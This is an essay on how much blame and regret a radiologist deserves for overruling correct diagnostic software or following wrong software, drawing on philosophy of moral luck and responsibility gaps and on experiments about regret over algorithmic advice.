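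MacKenzie thinks the practice is worth having because it gives grieving parents someone to be angry with and perhaps later to forgive, and lets the driver show that he is willing to accept that role for their sake. One worry is that this only works if everyone pretends that the driver was at fault. MacKenzie replies that social practices can give things a new status, as they give a five-dollar bill its value, so the parents can be angry with the man who killed their child without believing that he drove badly.

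Such a practice may not suit a hospital as well. Most lorry drivers will never kill anyone, but a radiologist who reads thousands of scans a year will almost certainly miss something serious, probably more than once. If she were expected to feel full agent-regret after every miss, it could wear her out. MacKenzie accepts that too much agent-regret can be paralysing, which is one reason friends console the driver. Philosophical argument can't settle how much is too much for someone who makes such decisions every night, because that depends on the regret's effects.

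Sussman's own argument starts from self-defence. A child in the path of a lorry could rightly use force to stop it, even though the driver is innocent. Bad luck has briefly made the driver and the child's family enemies. Afterwards, they need a way to acknowledge that they are back on ordinary terms, and they borrow the customs of apology and forgiveness because they have nothing better. Similarly, if the man with the headache had known about his bleed, he could rightly have refused to leave the emergency department. The lucky colleague's patient would have had no such claim. Sussman can therefore explain why only one of the two radiologists has something to apologise for, without saying that she is more to blame.

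The weakness of this account is that the man never knew there was anything to fight about, and it's hard to believe that the radiologist's pain concerns a conflict that neither of them noticed. Sussman also considers a simpler explanation, that people excuse themselves too easily, so a decent driver should assume he was at fault until someone less biased clears him. In a hospital, someone can often clear the radiologist by checking whether the scanner produced the same line all night. If self-doubt were the whole explanation, her agent-regret should end once she is cleared. MacKenzie thinks some agent-regret survives such reassurance. Someone whose clam chowder sets off a guest's unknown shellfish allergy will still want to apologise, even though the host is clearly not at fault.

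These defences make a reasonable case that the radiologist should feel bad about her part in the man's injury and do something for him, even if she decided well, but they don't show that she should think she decided badly. Wojtowicz argues in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* that other people should also find ways to respond, without blame, to someone who has caused harm through no fault of their own, and looks to tort law and restorative justice for ideas.

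### The right answer was on the screen

Unlike the lorry driver, the radiologist had the right answer in front of her and rejected it. To make his case more like hers, suppose his cab has a sensor that beeps when a child is near the road. It beeps, and he looks, sees nobody and drives on. Then a child runs out. He will probably feel much worse than a driver who had no warning, but is he more to blame?

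How much the driver is to blame for ignoring the sensor depends on how reliable it is. If it beeps at every lamp post and has been beeping all morning, he is no more to blame than if he had no sensor. If it almost never beeps without reason, he should have slowed down. The sensor was right about the child in both cases, so that can't be why he is more to blame in the second.

The same test works for the radiologist. Suppose her software were replaced with a program that flags half of all scans at random. It happens to flag the man's scan, she reads the scan as clean, and he has a bleed. The program was right, but because it flags scans at random, the chance of a bleed was still 2.3% and she was right to dismiss the flag. With the original software, the chance was 17% and she should have acted. The two cases differ only in the machine's reliability, since the machine was correct and the man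 suffered the same injury in both. If we keep the reliability the same and change only whether the machine was correct, we are back to the unlucky radiologist and her lucky colleague, who are equally at fault.

When the software has flagged a scan, "the software was right" and "the man has a bleed" are the same fact. Anyone who accepts that the bleed was bad luck therefore can't blame the radiologist for rejecting a correct answer, though some people will still feel that the rejection must count for something. Those who think bad outcomes do increase blame should be careful not to count the bleed twice.

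Overruling software that was right doesn't always harm the patient, because a small bleed sometimes clears up by itself. Suppose a later scan shows that the software was right, but the man is fine. The radiologist may wince when she finds out, but she doesn't seem to owe him anything more than her lucky colleague owes her own patient.

Nagel notes that nobody wins a Nobel Prize for a theory that turns out to be wrong, however brilliant the reasoning. So luck affects how much credit people get for being right. But a prize rewards a discovery, and someone who doesn't win it hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. Similarly, the missed bleed makes the radiologist's record worse, and she may reasonably mind that, but it isn't a reason to blame her.

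A correct flag can still be useful evidence for someone who doesn't know how good the software is. Suppose a reviewer thinks the hospital is equally likely to have the original software, which flags 90% of bleeds, or the random program, which flags 50%. After learning that it flagged a real bleed, the reviewer should put the chance that it was the original software at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. That makes it somewhat more likely that the radiologist should have acted on the flag. If the hospital already has records of thousands of flags, one more correct flag barely changes the estimate of how good the software is.

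Whether her decision was reasonable depends on how reliable she had reason to think the software was. Suppose the hospital gave her the 90% figures in good faith, but on this ward the software clears only 60% of clean scans. The true rates would put the chance of a bleed at about 5%, below the threshold, but on the figures she had, she should still have kept the man in. Likewise, if the software is excellent but was installed yesterday without any figures, nobody can fairly expect her to treat its flags as excellent evidence.

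### Should she have known?

People usually have an excuse if they didn't know about a danger, unless they should have known. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance. Sussman says that people can rationally feel remorse for being careless, inattentive or culpably ignorant, even if they meant no harm. Could a professional who wrongly overrules a machine be culpably ignorant?

Half of the software's flags are false and the radiologist's own reading was negative, so she wasn't at fault for believing that there was no bleed, only for sending the man home. The argument that she could have known about the bleed by believing the software would succeed if the software were much better. If it caught 99% of bleeds and flagged only 1 in 1,000 clean scans, the chance of a bleed after a flag and a negative reading would be about 96%. She would then have no good reason to believe that the scan was clean,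 and not knowing about the bleed would be a poor excuse.

She may also be culpably ignorant about the software. Suppose the hospital ran a half-hour session on how often flags turn out to be real, but she skipped it and now thinks most flags are false alarms. Given that belief, it made sense to dismiss this one, but she is to blame for having the belief. Like the driver who put off the brake check, she made her mistake earlier, when she skipped the session weeks before anyone got hurt.

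Her colleagues who skipped the session made the same mistake. If equal fault deserves equal blame, they deserve as much blame for skipping it as she does, even if none of them has since dismissed a correct flag. A hospital that disciplines only the radiologist whose patient came back punishes her partly for bad luck.

Even if the hospital never told anyone how often the flags were real, she might still be at fault for not making a quick check before dismissing this one. She could have looked at the line again, compared it with the previous patient's scan or phoned a colleague. If a minute's work would probably have revealed the bleed and she had a minute to spare, she should have known. But hindsight bias makes it easy to exaggerate how much a second look would have revealed.

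### Regretting the harm, the choice and the distrust

When the radiologist says she regrets overruling the software, she could mean at least three things: that she regrets the harm to the man, her choice to dismiss the flag, or her distrust of a good source. The table shows that these don't always occur together. It assumes that acting on the flag would have helped every patient with a bleed, and that, except in the last row, 10% of scans show one.

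| What happened | The harm | The choice | The distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knew that the flags were reliable but ignored this one, and there was a bleed. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She did the same, but there was no bleed. | No | Yes | Yes |
| She had seen the same line on every scan since midnight, and there was a bleed. | Yes | No | No |
| She accepted the 17% chance but thought a night on the ward nearly as bad as a missed bleed, and there was one. | Yes | Yes | No |
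| Only 3% of scans show a bleed. She ignored the flag out of habit, and there was a bleed. | Yes | No | Yes |

Regretting the harm is appropriate whenever a different decision would have gone better for the patient, however good the actual decision was. For the radiologist, this is agent-regret. The emergency doctor who relied on her report and sent the man home may feel something similar. *An encompassing account of regret* (2025) argues that regret can be appropriate even for things that were not our mistakes and that we did not cause, which would allow for the doctor's regret.

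A professional has reason to regret her choice if she should have decided differently on the evidence she had, whether or not anyone came to harm. A colleague who dismissed a flag at 17% should regret it too, even if no harm followed, though nothing is likely to prompt her to.

It makes sense for her to regret her distrust if she gave the flag less weight than she had reason to. In the last row of the table, the chance of a bleed was 5.5%, so dismissing the flag was the right choice, but she did so without giving it any weight. If she had ignored a colleague in the same way, she might owe them an apology. The software has no feelings to hurt, so her regret would be about her own poor judgement and the risk to future patients.

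Can a professional regret going against a good source even if she was right to do so? Fives (2026), in *Regret for the Defeated Directive*, argues that something similar is possible with instructions from an authority. An instruction can be outweighed and still be binding, so it can be rational to regret not following it. It stops being binding only if the conditions that gave rise to it no longer hold.

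But a flag is usually evidence, not an instruction, and Sussman argues that outweighed evidence differs from an outweighed duty. A doctor who rightly neglects one patient to treat several others may still owe that patient an explanation, but a person who has weighed all the evidence and is convinced has no similar obligation left over from the evidence that pointed the other way. So the mere fact that the radiologist went against the flag gives her no reason to regret distrusting it. If the hospital required a second reading of every flagged scan, though, and she skipped the man's to deal with a more urgent patient, she might be right to skip it and still owe him an explanation.

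## Does following the machine make an error less one's own?

Suppose the radiologist makes the opposite error. The software marks the man's scan as clean, but she sees a thin bright line under the skull and thinks it is blood. She decides that the software is probably right and reports no bleed. The man goes home, and the next afternoon he comes back drowsy with a large bleed. With the original software, the chance of a bleed was 16%, which is above the 9% threshold, so she made a bad decision.

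A doctor who chose to follow a machine that was wrong may feel that the mistake was partly the software's. Philosophers who discuss this mostly write about driverless cars and weapons, so applying their arguments to her case takes some inference.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible. On Matthias's account, people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. Someone who operates a machine according to the manual accepts responsibility for what it does, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't work as the manual describes. But a machine that learns can go wrong in ways that neither the operator nor the manufacturer could have predicted. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued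 in 2007 that the machine can't be responsible either, because ideas like guilt and punishment make little sense when applied to it.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. He rejects the idea of having a human expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because nobody would need the program if an expert were available. The radiologist is such an expert. She looked at the scan, knew that the software sometimes missed bleeds and could have reported what she saw, so it's hard for her to claim that she had no control.

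Matthias also says that a person can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do. If the software were much better than the radiologist at finding bleeds, correcting it might do more harm than good, and she would be in control only in name. She would still choose whether to rely on it, though, and she can explain why she trusted it even if she can't explain why it missed the bleed.

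Sparrow himself later made a similar point about medicine. In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) note that doctors never know for certain whether a cancer will respond to a drug, but we can still ask whether prescribing it was reasonable. They think we should treat AI the same way. The designer is responsible for how well the AI performs, the doctor and the hospital usually share responsibility for using it, and the treating doctor is responsible for acting on its output. Sometimes nobody did anything wrong, as when a patient has an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Sparrow and Hatherley don't count that as a responsibility gap. They think a gap would arise only if the machine were something like a moral agent, and software that looks for blood on scans isn't one.

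### The nearest human

The radiologist may also get more blame than she deserves. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

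Operators can attract this blame by overruling a machine or by relying on one. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. The reactor core partly melted. Early news coverage focused on human error, although the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generators and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's factory-fitted safety features did not work while that software was driving. The local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

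Elish studied a few famous accidents, mainly through American news coverage, so her examples don't show how often this happens. She also gives a counterexample from medicine, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The machine's operators could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and investigators had months to trace it before the story came out. The radiologist who saw the bright line did have a warning, which makes her easier to blame.

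With the original software, she deserves some of that blame, because she dismissed a 16% chance of a bleed. The hospital may deserve some too. Price (2024) warns in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4* that regulators and designers often picture a doctor with the time and training to evaluate each recommendation, when real doctors are short of time. If a hospital relies on the radiologist to catch the software's mistakes but gives her a few seconds per scan, she is there mainly to take the blame.

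### Taking responsibility

In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, Enoch (2011) distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. People are responsible for their own actions whether or not they accept it, and nobody today can become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's slave-owning, whatever they say. Enoch thinks people can also choose to become responsible for some things they aren't already responsible for, such as the actions of their young children and the uncontrolled consequences of their own actions. Sometimes they have a duty to do so. On this view, the lorry driver isn't responsible for the child's death but may have a duty to take responsibility for it, so bad luck changes what he ought to do without making him more to blame.

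The radiologist's decision to trust the software was her own action, so she is already responsible for it. The software's failure to flag the bleed is more like the behaviour of someone's young child. She could take responsibility for the failure by telling the man "we missed it" instead of "the software missed it".

As Boll (2024) notes in *The Pluralist View of Taking Responsibility*, philosophers have also asked whether people can take responsibility for what AI does. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, considers whether someone could do this just by saying so, as people give permission by consenting. He rejects an earlier proposal that a military commander should accept liability in advance, but argues that suitably placed people can declare themselves responsible. The main objection is that saying "I am responsible" doesn't make it true.

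In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener replies that some responsibility was there all along. He thinks people owe an answer whenever they cause a harm they had a duty to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. The lorry driver might only need to say that he did his best and couldn't control what happened. So when AI causes harm, the trouble is that too many people are responsible. Developers, testers, regulators and users may all owe an answer, and it's impractical to demand one from everybody but unfair to single out a few. If someone volunteers to answer, it becomes fair to hold them to account.

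The best volunteer might be the head of department who chose the software. The risk is that the night radiologist will volunteer instead, because she met the man and probably feels worst.

Kiener also argues that sharing responsibility with more people doesn't leave each person with less. The man would have received treatment if the software had flagged the bleed or if the radiologist had acted on what she saw, so both failures were necessary for the harm. On Kiener's view, she and the people behind the software therefore both owe the man an answer. How strong her obligation is may depend on how much she contributed, but she can't escape it by pointing to them. When a radiologist wrongly overrides the software, the software has worked, so she has fewer people to share the explaining with.

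His argument doesn't fit a missed bleed perfectly, because it covers only harms that people caused and sets aside those they merely failed to prevent. But finding bleeds was the radiologist's job, so this seems a poor excuse for refusing to answer.

### Responsibility for a case and for a policy

So far, the radiologist should have acted on what she saw. Now suppose the hospital buys better software, which catches 98% of bleeds and clears 98% of clean scans. As before, 10% of scans show a bleed, a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and the radiologist and the software make errors independently. The table compares four policies over 10,000 scans.

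| Policy | Missed bleeds | False alarms | Total errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the software every time | 20 | 180 | 200 | 380 |
| Act if either finds a bleed | 4 | 621 | 625 | 661 |
| Act only if both find a bleed | 216 | 9 | 225 | 2,169 |
| Follow the radiologist's reading | 200 | 450 | 650 | 2,450 |

Following the software every time gives the fewest errors and the lowest cost, even though the radiologist would spot 16 of the 20 bleeds it misses. She would also see blood in 441 clean scans that the software passes, and she can't tell the 16 from the 441. When she sees blood in a scan the software passes, the chance of a bleed is therefore 16 in 457, or 3.5%, well below the threshold.

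Anyone who adopts this policy should expect about 16 people in every 10,000 to go home with a bleed that a doctor had seen. If the man is one of them, the radiologist is responsible for following the policy in his case, and whoever adopted the policy is responsible for the fact that such cases will happen. The hospital adopted it if it told staff to follow the software, and the radiologist did if following the software is her own habit.

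Those who adopted the policy have something to regret if they should have chosen a better one. Suppose a second radiologist, as accurate as the first and with independent errors, read the 457 scans on which the first sees blood but the software detects none. That would catch about 13 of the 16 bleeds and add about 22 false alarms. The hospital should regret the policy if it could easily have arranged this but never thought of it, and has much less to regret if it had nobody to read the extra scans. Turning against the policy just because one of the expected errors happened would be outcome bias, though 60 such cases instead of 16 would be a good reason to check whether the software is as accurate as the hospital believed.

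### Doesn't she owe this patient her own judgement?

The man might say that he came to see a doctor and that the doctor saw the blood. Price thinks patients would probably want their doctors to put each patient's outcome first, regardless of how that affects the accuracy of the whole system. This seems like a reason for the radiologist to rely on her own judgment.

But the man's chance of a bleed was only 3.5%, so a doctor who considered only his interests would also have followed the software. The man's interests conflict with the policy only if he differs from the patients the figures describe.

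Suppose he had a seizure on arrival, and 30% of such patients have a bleed. The software analyzes only the image. If she sees blood and the software doesn't detect any, the chance of a bleed is now about 12%, and she should act. So the best policy is to follow the software unless she has important information that wasn't available to it. She owes the man enough attention to notice the seizure, so she fails him if she follows the software without reading his notes, even if the scan is clean.

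He may also weigh the outcomes differently. If he thinks a missed bleed is more than about 28 times as bad as an unnecessary night on the ward, a 3.5% chance is enough to justify staying. Someone could ask him how much he would mind staying the night, which he can answer even though he can't judge whether the line is blood.

Price adds that some patients may feel that a machine's decision harms their dignity. A patient could reasonably choose a person's judgement for that reason, even knowing it is less accurate, but a doctor shouldn't assume that her patient would. Price also notes that doctors may want to stay in control to protect their jobs and prestige. When the figures show that the software is more accurate, a doctor who insists that she owes patients her own judgement should consider whether she is partly protecting her own position.

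### Regretting a case under a good policy

It may seem inconsistent for the radiologist to regret the case but still endorse the policy of following the software. A sceptic could say that she doesn't regret anything she did and is only disappointed that the software missed the bleed.

But she could have acted on what she saw, and the man would have done better if she had. As in the scanner-fault case, she can regret the harm without thinking that she chose badly.

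Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that a reason "does not evaporate even though one was justified in not conforming to it". It becomes a reason to do the next best thing. In Kiener's example, a parent who had a reason to take the children to the beach today but didn't should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The radiologist always had a reason to protect the man from a bleed, and she still has it after following a good policy. She can now act on it by telling him what she saw, explaining why she followed the software and apologising.

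Matthias warns that good statistics don't settle who is responsible for a machine's error, since they don't guarantee that it won't make one. The man may find the 98% figure equally unsatisfying. But she would be giving it as her reason for trusting the software, not to deny that she owes him an explanation.

She has reason to regret the case, but not the policy of following the software, if no better policy was available. Her regret becomes inconsistent with that policy if it persuades her to trust her own reading over the software's next time. If she acted every time she saw blood and the software didn't, she would keep about 28 people without a bleed in hospital for each bleed she caught. She can't consistently think that this would be a mistake and that she should have done it for the man.

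### Compared with a wrong override

With the original software, the radiologist wrongly overrode a flag when the chance of a bleed was 17%, and wrongly deferred to the software over her own reading when the chance was 16%. She should have kept both men in. If they suffered the same injury, the evidence and the harm are practically equal, and it's hard to see why either error should be morally worse.

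How much the professional is at fault depends on how much weight she had reason to give her own reading and the machine's flag, not on which of them turned out to be correct. Giving up a correct belief of her own might seem worse than rejecting a correct answer from a machine, but the belief's being correct doesn't add to her fault. If she knew the software's error rates, she gave the flag too little weight when she wrongly overrode it, and her own reading too little when she wrongly deferred to the software.

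Her decision was worse if she followed the software because she expected less blame that way, or if she overruled it to show the trainees that she was better than a machine, because she then put her own protection or pride ahead of the man's safety. But she could have made either error without a bad motive.

Wrongly deferring to a machine is more worrying than wrongly overruling it in one respect, because the same mistake can happen in many places. Sparrow and Hatherley point out that an incompetent doctor might harm dozens of patients, whereas a faulty AI could affect hundreds of thousands. If the new software regularly misses one kind of bleed, radiologists in many hospitals may see the blood, defer to the software, and send the patient home. The log will show this as agreement unless someone records the doubt, whereas a wrong override appears as a flag and a dismissal.

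The radiologist who follows the software against her own reading should therefore write down what she saw. This takes a few seconds and doesn't require her to change her decision. If she writes nothing, the next radiologist who sees such a line may assume that nobody else has ever disagreed with the software about one.

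## Which do people regret more, overruling a machine that was right or following one that was wrong?

The radiologist has now dismissed a correct flag and accepted a wrong all-clear. The two decisions were about equally bad, but the radiologist might regret one more than the other.

In the only experiment below that directly compares these two errors, participants reported almost the same regret, on average, after either one. They were mostly young adults who imagined buying plane tickets, a jacket or shares. The other experiments mostly compare relying on a machine with relying on a person, and none of them tested doctors.

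### What the theories predict

Norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller published in 1986, holds that people react more strongly to a bad outcome if it came from an unusual choice, because it is easier to imagine the usual choice instead. *Three Essays on Norms* (Bogard, 2022) gives the example of two people who are each robbed by a hitchhiker they picked up. One routinely picks up hitchhikers and the other otherwise never does. Most people expect the second to feel more regret.

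Norm theory predicts that the radiologist's regret depends on what is normal in her department, so it can predict opposite results for two hospitals that use the same software. If everyone in her department acts on the software's flags, dismissing one is unusual, and the theory predicts she will regret a wrong override more. She will regret wrongly following the software more if her colleagues all go by their own reading, because she can easily imagine reporting the blood she saw.

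It isn't obvious which choice counts as normal. In *What is normal?*, Feldman distinguishes between a person's past behaviour, expectations and social norms. These can conflict. If the radiologist has overruled the software all year in a department that follows it, another override is normal for her but unusual for the department.

What doctors do may also differ from what they think they should do. McLennan, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, surveyed 844 students who were starting medical school in Munich in October 2019. Of those who answered the question, 82.5% agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail if it conflicts with a well-tested and accurate algorithm about treatment, and 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should. Yet the ear clinicians in Yi and colleagues' experiment accepted the AI's diagnosis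 in 79% of disagreements, with rates of 66% among professors and 84% among senior residents. Overruling the AI was therefore unusual among those clinicians, even though it is what most of the students thought a physician should do.

According to the second theory, which psychologists call the action effect, people tend to regret a bad outcome more if it came from something they did than from something they failed to do. Both of the radiologist's errors ended with her doing nothing for the man, so in that sense the effect doesn't predict which she would regret more.

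The errors do differ in whether she changed her mind. She stuck with a wrong first reading when she overruled the software, but gave up a correct one when she followed it. Most overrides probably involve sticking with a first opinion, as Yi and colleagues' clinicians did in 90 of the 104 cases in which they rejected the AI's diagnosis. If changing one's mind feels like an action, the action effect predicts that people will regret wrongly following the software more. But overruling the software could also feel like an action, and following it more like letting things take their course. Bogard suggests that people may see any departure from a norm as an action, which would make them regret wrongly overruling the software more in a department where following it is the norm.

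The action effect also varies with the situation. In four experiments reported in *Norm theory and the action-effect*, Feldman and Albarracín (2016) found that social norms affected how much regret people associated with action compared with inaction. Zeelenberg and his co-authors (2002) argue that the effect can reverse when something has already gone wrong, because people then expect action. The man arrived with a headache after a fall, so the radiologist may find it harder to forgive herself for doing nothing than for keeping him in unnecessarily. She would then regret either of her two errors more than a false alarm, but this doesn't show which of the two she would regret more.

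The psychologists Terry Connolly and Marcel Zeelenberg proposed the third theory, decision justification theory, in which regret combines the thought that the outcome was bad with self-blame for a choice one cannot justify. An unusual choice may then cause more regret because it is harder to defend. Later experiments on anticipated regret support this theory, as people expected more regret after a careless decision than after a careful one. When the story specified how careful the decision was, how normal it was and whether it meant acting or doing nothing, only carefulness made a significant difference.

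If the radiologist knew the software's error rates, her two errors were about equally hard to justify, so decision justification theory predicts similar regret after each. How she reached the decision would matter more. If she dismissed the flag after studying the bright line for five minutes, she would have less to blame herself for than if she accepted an all-clear because she wanted to finish her list. Koon conjectures that people can't justify relying on an opaque model. If so, she would regret wrongly following the software somewhat more, at least if she can explain her own reading better.

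### Rejecting good advice and following bad advice

Stachowicz and Idzikowska make the direct comparison in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?* They recruited 366 people through social media and excluded 154, including those who did not finish or took too little or too much time. The remaining 212 had an average age of 27. Each participant imagined being the main character in three stories, about plane tickets, a winter jacket and shares. Some received advice from an AI algorithm and others from a human expert. Some followed the advice in all three stories and others rejected it.

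Every story ended badly. In the first, the adviser suggested waiting to buy a ticket because the price might fall. Participants who followed this advice saw the price rise from 542 to 778 złoty. Those who rejected it bought at 778 złoty and then saw the price fall to 542. Both groups lost the same amount, one by following wrong advice and the other by rejecting right advice.

| Mean regret, from 1 to 5 | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
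|---|---|---|
| **AI algorithm** | 4.10 | 3.93 |
| **Human expert** | 3.96 | 4.07 |

Participants regretted following a wrong algorithm slightly more than rejecting a right one. Going by the published standard errors, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Regret was about the same for following and rejecting advice when averaged over both kinds of adviser, and about the same for algorithms and experts when averaged over following and rejecting.

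The pattern reversed for human experts. People regretted rejecting an expert who was right slightly more than following one who was wrong. This interaction between type of adviser and choice was only just significant (p = .049). Stachowicz and Idzikowska had predicted that following a wrong expert would cause more regret than following a wrong algorithm. Average regret was instead higher for the algorithm, but neither that difference nor the one between rejecting a right expert and rejecting a right algorithm was statistically significant.

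The regret score was also unreliable. It averaged two ratings: how much people wished they had chosen differently and how responsible they felt for what happened. Cronbach's alpha, which shows how well a set of questions measures the same thing, was between .26 and .51, while researchers usually want at least .7. Someone who followed bad advice might strongly wish she hadn't but hold the adviser partly responsible, and the average would not show this. A real difference can be missed with a score this noisy, so the study doesn't show that people regret the two errors equally.

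The results also varied between the stories. These averages combine the algorithm and the expert:

| Mean regret, from 1 to 5 | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Plane tickets** | 4.13 | 3.98 |
| **Winter jacket** | 3.94 | 3.69 |
| **Shares** | 4.02 | 4.33 |

The share story was the only one in which people regretted rejecting the advice more than following it. It may offer the fairest comparison, because participants invested either way. In the other two stories, those who followed the advice waited and those who rejected it bought, so the study can't separate the effect of following advice from the effect of waiting. Under the action effect, people should regret buying more than waiting, but in these two stories they regretted waiting more. Perhaps letting a good price go is especially annoying.

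The share story also had the most at stake. The chosen shares lost 35% while the alternative gained 25%, and the investor failed to save enough for a deposit on a home. Stachowicz and Idzikowska suggest that such a large missed gain may have made the rejected advice hard to forget. But they used only one story for each kind of decision, so this is a guess. If it's right, wrongly overruling a machine might be more painful when its recommendation would have prevented a serious injury.

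Disappointment followed a different pattern. Participants were more disappointed after following a wrong expert than after rejecting a right one (3.71 against 3.28). With the algorithm, the two mistakes disappointed them about equally (3.47 against 3.54). Stachowicz and Idzikowska had expected a wrong algorithm to disappoint people more than a wrong expert, because people expect machines to be accurate, but they found no evidence of this.

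The largest difference by far was in people's willingness to take the same source's advice next time, which averaged 3.75 out of 5 after they rejected right advice and 1.95 after they followed wrong advice. For the algorithm alone, the figures were 3.56 and 1.86. People may simply prefer an adviser that was right, because everyone who rejected the advice learned that the adviser was right, and everyone who followed it learned that the adviser was wrong. The experiment therefore can't show whether following the advice itself affected their willingness.

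### Does using AI add to the regret?

If people regret relying on a machine more than relying on a person, following a machine that was wrong could cause more regret than the theories suggest. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) tested this in *Would I regret being different?* with 245 adults in the UK. Participants imagined that they had just joined a consulting firm and had to write a market report. They could ask a senior analyst for help or use an AI tool such as ChatGPT, and they noticed which of these their colleagues or their manager usually chose. They then read which one they had used and that the client disliked the report. They rated their regret on five questions, which reliably measured the same thing.

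Using AI raised regret by 0.89 points on a five-point scale, and going against the norm raised it by 0.25. Whether the norm came from colleagues or the manager made no significant difference. The table combines those two groups, using averages calculated from the published figures.

| Mean regret, from 1 to 5 | Others usually ask the analyst | Others usually use AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Used AI** | 4.32 | 3.90 |
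| **Asked the analyst** | 3.19 | 3.25 |

People who used AI felt less regret if everyone else used it too, but they still felt more than people who asked the analyst. Those who asked the analyst felt about the same regret whatever others did. This does not fit well with norm theory, which predicts that they would regret asking the analyst more at a firm where people usually use AI.

Decision justification theory may explain this better. Asking a senior colleague is easy to defend at almost any firm. Participants explained their choice in their own words, and those who had asked the analyst were more likely to say that an expert would do better work. Those who had used AI were more likely to say that it was quicker or that they hadn't wanted to bother anyone, which are weak defences once the client has complained.

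We can learn little about wrong overrides from this experiment, because no participant rejected a recommendation from the AI. Participants also compared AI with a more senior person, while the radiologist compares the software with her own reading. She may find it easier to forgive herself for trusting the software over her own reading than for trusting it over a more senior colleague.

Bogard and Suzanne Shu found that norms mattered more. In their first experiment, 1,168 online participants read about Smith, whose blood test for a rare condition wrongly came back clear. Some participants learned that a doctor nearly always analyses such tests, and others that an algorithm does. Smith chose either the usual method or the other one, and participants estimated Smith's regret on a scale from 0 to 6.

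Going against the norm added 1.14 points to expected regret, and choosing the algorithm added 0.58. When doctors usually did the analysis, participants expected 1.72 points more regret after the algorithm's error than after the doctor's. When algorithms usually did it, they expected 0.55 points less, a reversal that norm theory predicts.

The reversal did not recur in a second experiment with 548 people. When algorithms were the norm, participants expected Smith to regret choosing the algorithm more than choosing a doctor, by a negligible 0.08 points. Bogard writes that the regret results replicated, but only the broad pattern did. Choosing the algorithm again added much more regret when doctors were the norm than when algorithms were.

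The studies used different scales, so the next table gives each effect as a share of its scale's full range.

| Added regret | Using AI | Going against the norm |
|---|---|---|
| **Kornowicz and colleagues, market report** | 22% | 6% |
| **Bogard, first blood-test experiment** | 10% | 19% |
| **Bogard, second blood-test experiment** | 13% | 12% |

Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that the studies differ because they asked different questions about regret and because more is at stake in a medical test. Accuracy might also explain some of the difference. Bogard's participants learned that the usual method was 99% accurate but not how accurate the alternative was. Smith therefore gave up a highly accurate method for one of unstated accuracy, which would be hard to justify even if nobody cared about norms. Kornowicz and colleagues' participants had to rely on their own opinion of AI tools, and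 many may have thought that a senior analyst would do better.

This suggests that the radiologist would regret wrongly overruling the software more than wrongly following it if it had an excellent published record and her department usually followed it. If the software were new and untested on the ward, she might regret wrongly following it more. None of the experiments described here tested this prediction on doctors.

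Bogard's third experiment is closer to the radiologist's choice, because the alternative to the algorithm was the decision-maker's own forecast. Smith paid $10 to join a football betting pool with a $1,000 prize and lost. The 469 participants again expected more regret if Smith had gone against the norm, by 0.76 points. If Smith had followed the norm, the regret they expected did not differ significantly between Smith's own forecasts and the algorithm's. But Smith chose a forecasting method before seeing any forecasts, whereas the radiologist dismissed a flag she had seen on a particular scan. It may be easier to imagine her choosing differently.

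In Bogard's only experiment with real money, 911 participants saw ten forecasts of baseball players' careers, then chose whether a talent scout or an algorithm would determine their bonus. They were more likely to abandon the forecaster they had watched if it went against the norm. Bogard did not ask how much regret they felt, and people can switch advisers without feeling any.

### Feeling less responsible

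Following a machine could also reduce regret by making people feel less responsible. In Beretta and colleagues' phone experiment, participants went to a shop with one model in mind, bought another because a website or a shop assistant suggested it, and later realised that their first choice would have been better. This resembles the case where the radiologist wrongly defers to the machine, since she also gives up a correct first opinion.

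Participants who followed the website rated their responsibility at 6.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.4 for those who followed the shop assistant. That difference was not quite significant (p = .09). When they imagined the same situation a year later, the ratings were 6.4 and 8.1, a significant difference (p = .04). Regret did not differ significantly between the two groups either time.

These results are weak evidence. Beretta and colleagues started with 85 participants and report keeping 38, though their count of men and women in the final sample adds up to 51. With so few people, they could easily have missed a real difference in regret. The experiment also had no group that rejected the suggestion, so it can't show whether following a machine feels less like one's own error than overruling it.

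*Guidance Source Matters* (2025) found the opposite in an experiment in which people did a data-analysis task instead of imagining one. Participants who received guidance from AI reported a median regret of 5.0 over relying on it, compared with 2.0 for guidance from an expert or a group of analysts and 3.5 for guidance with no stated source. This supports Kornowicz and colleagues' finding that people regret relying on AI more, but it doesn't show what participants would have felt after ignoring good guidance.

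### What a better experiment would need

All of these experiments leave out what is at stake for the radiologist. She has spent years learning to read scans, so an error may threaten her view of herself as a competent doctor. A real man was hurt, and she may have to explain herself to him and to her colleagues. Someone who imagines overpaying for a jacket faces none of this. Fear of how others will judge her could make the error more painful, whether she overruled a machine that was right or followed one that was wrong.

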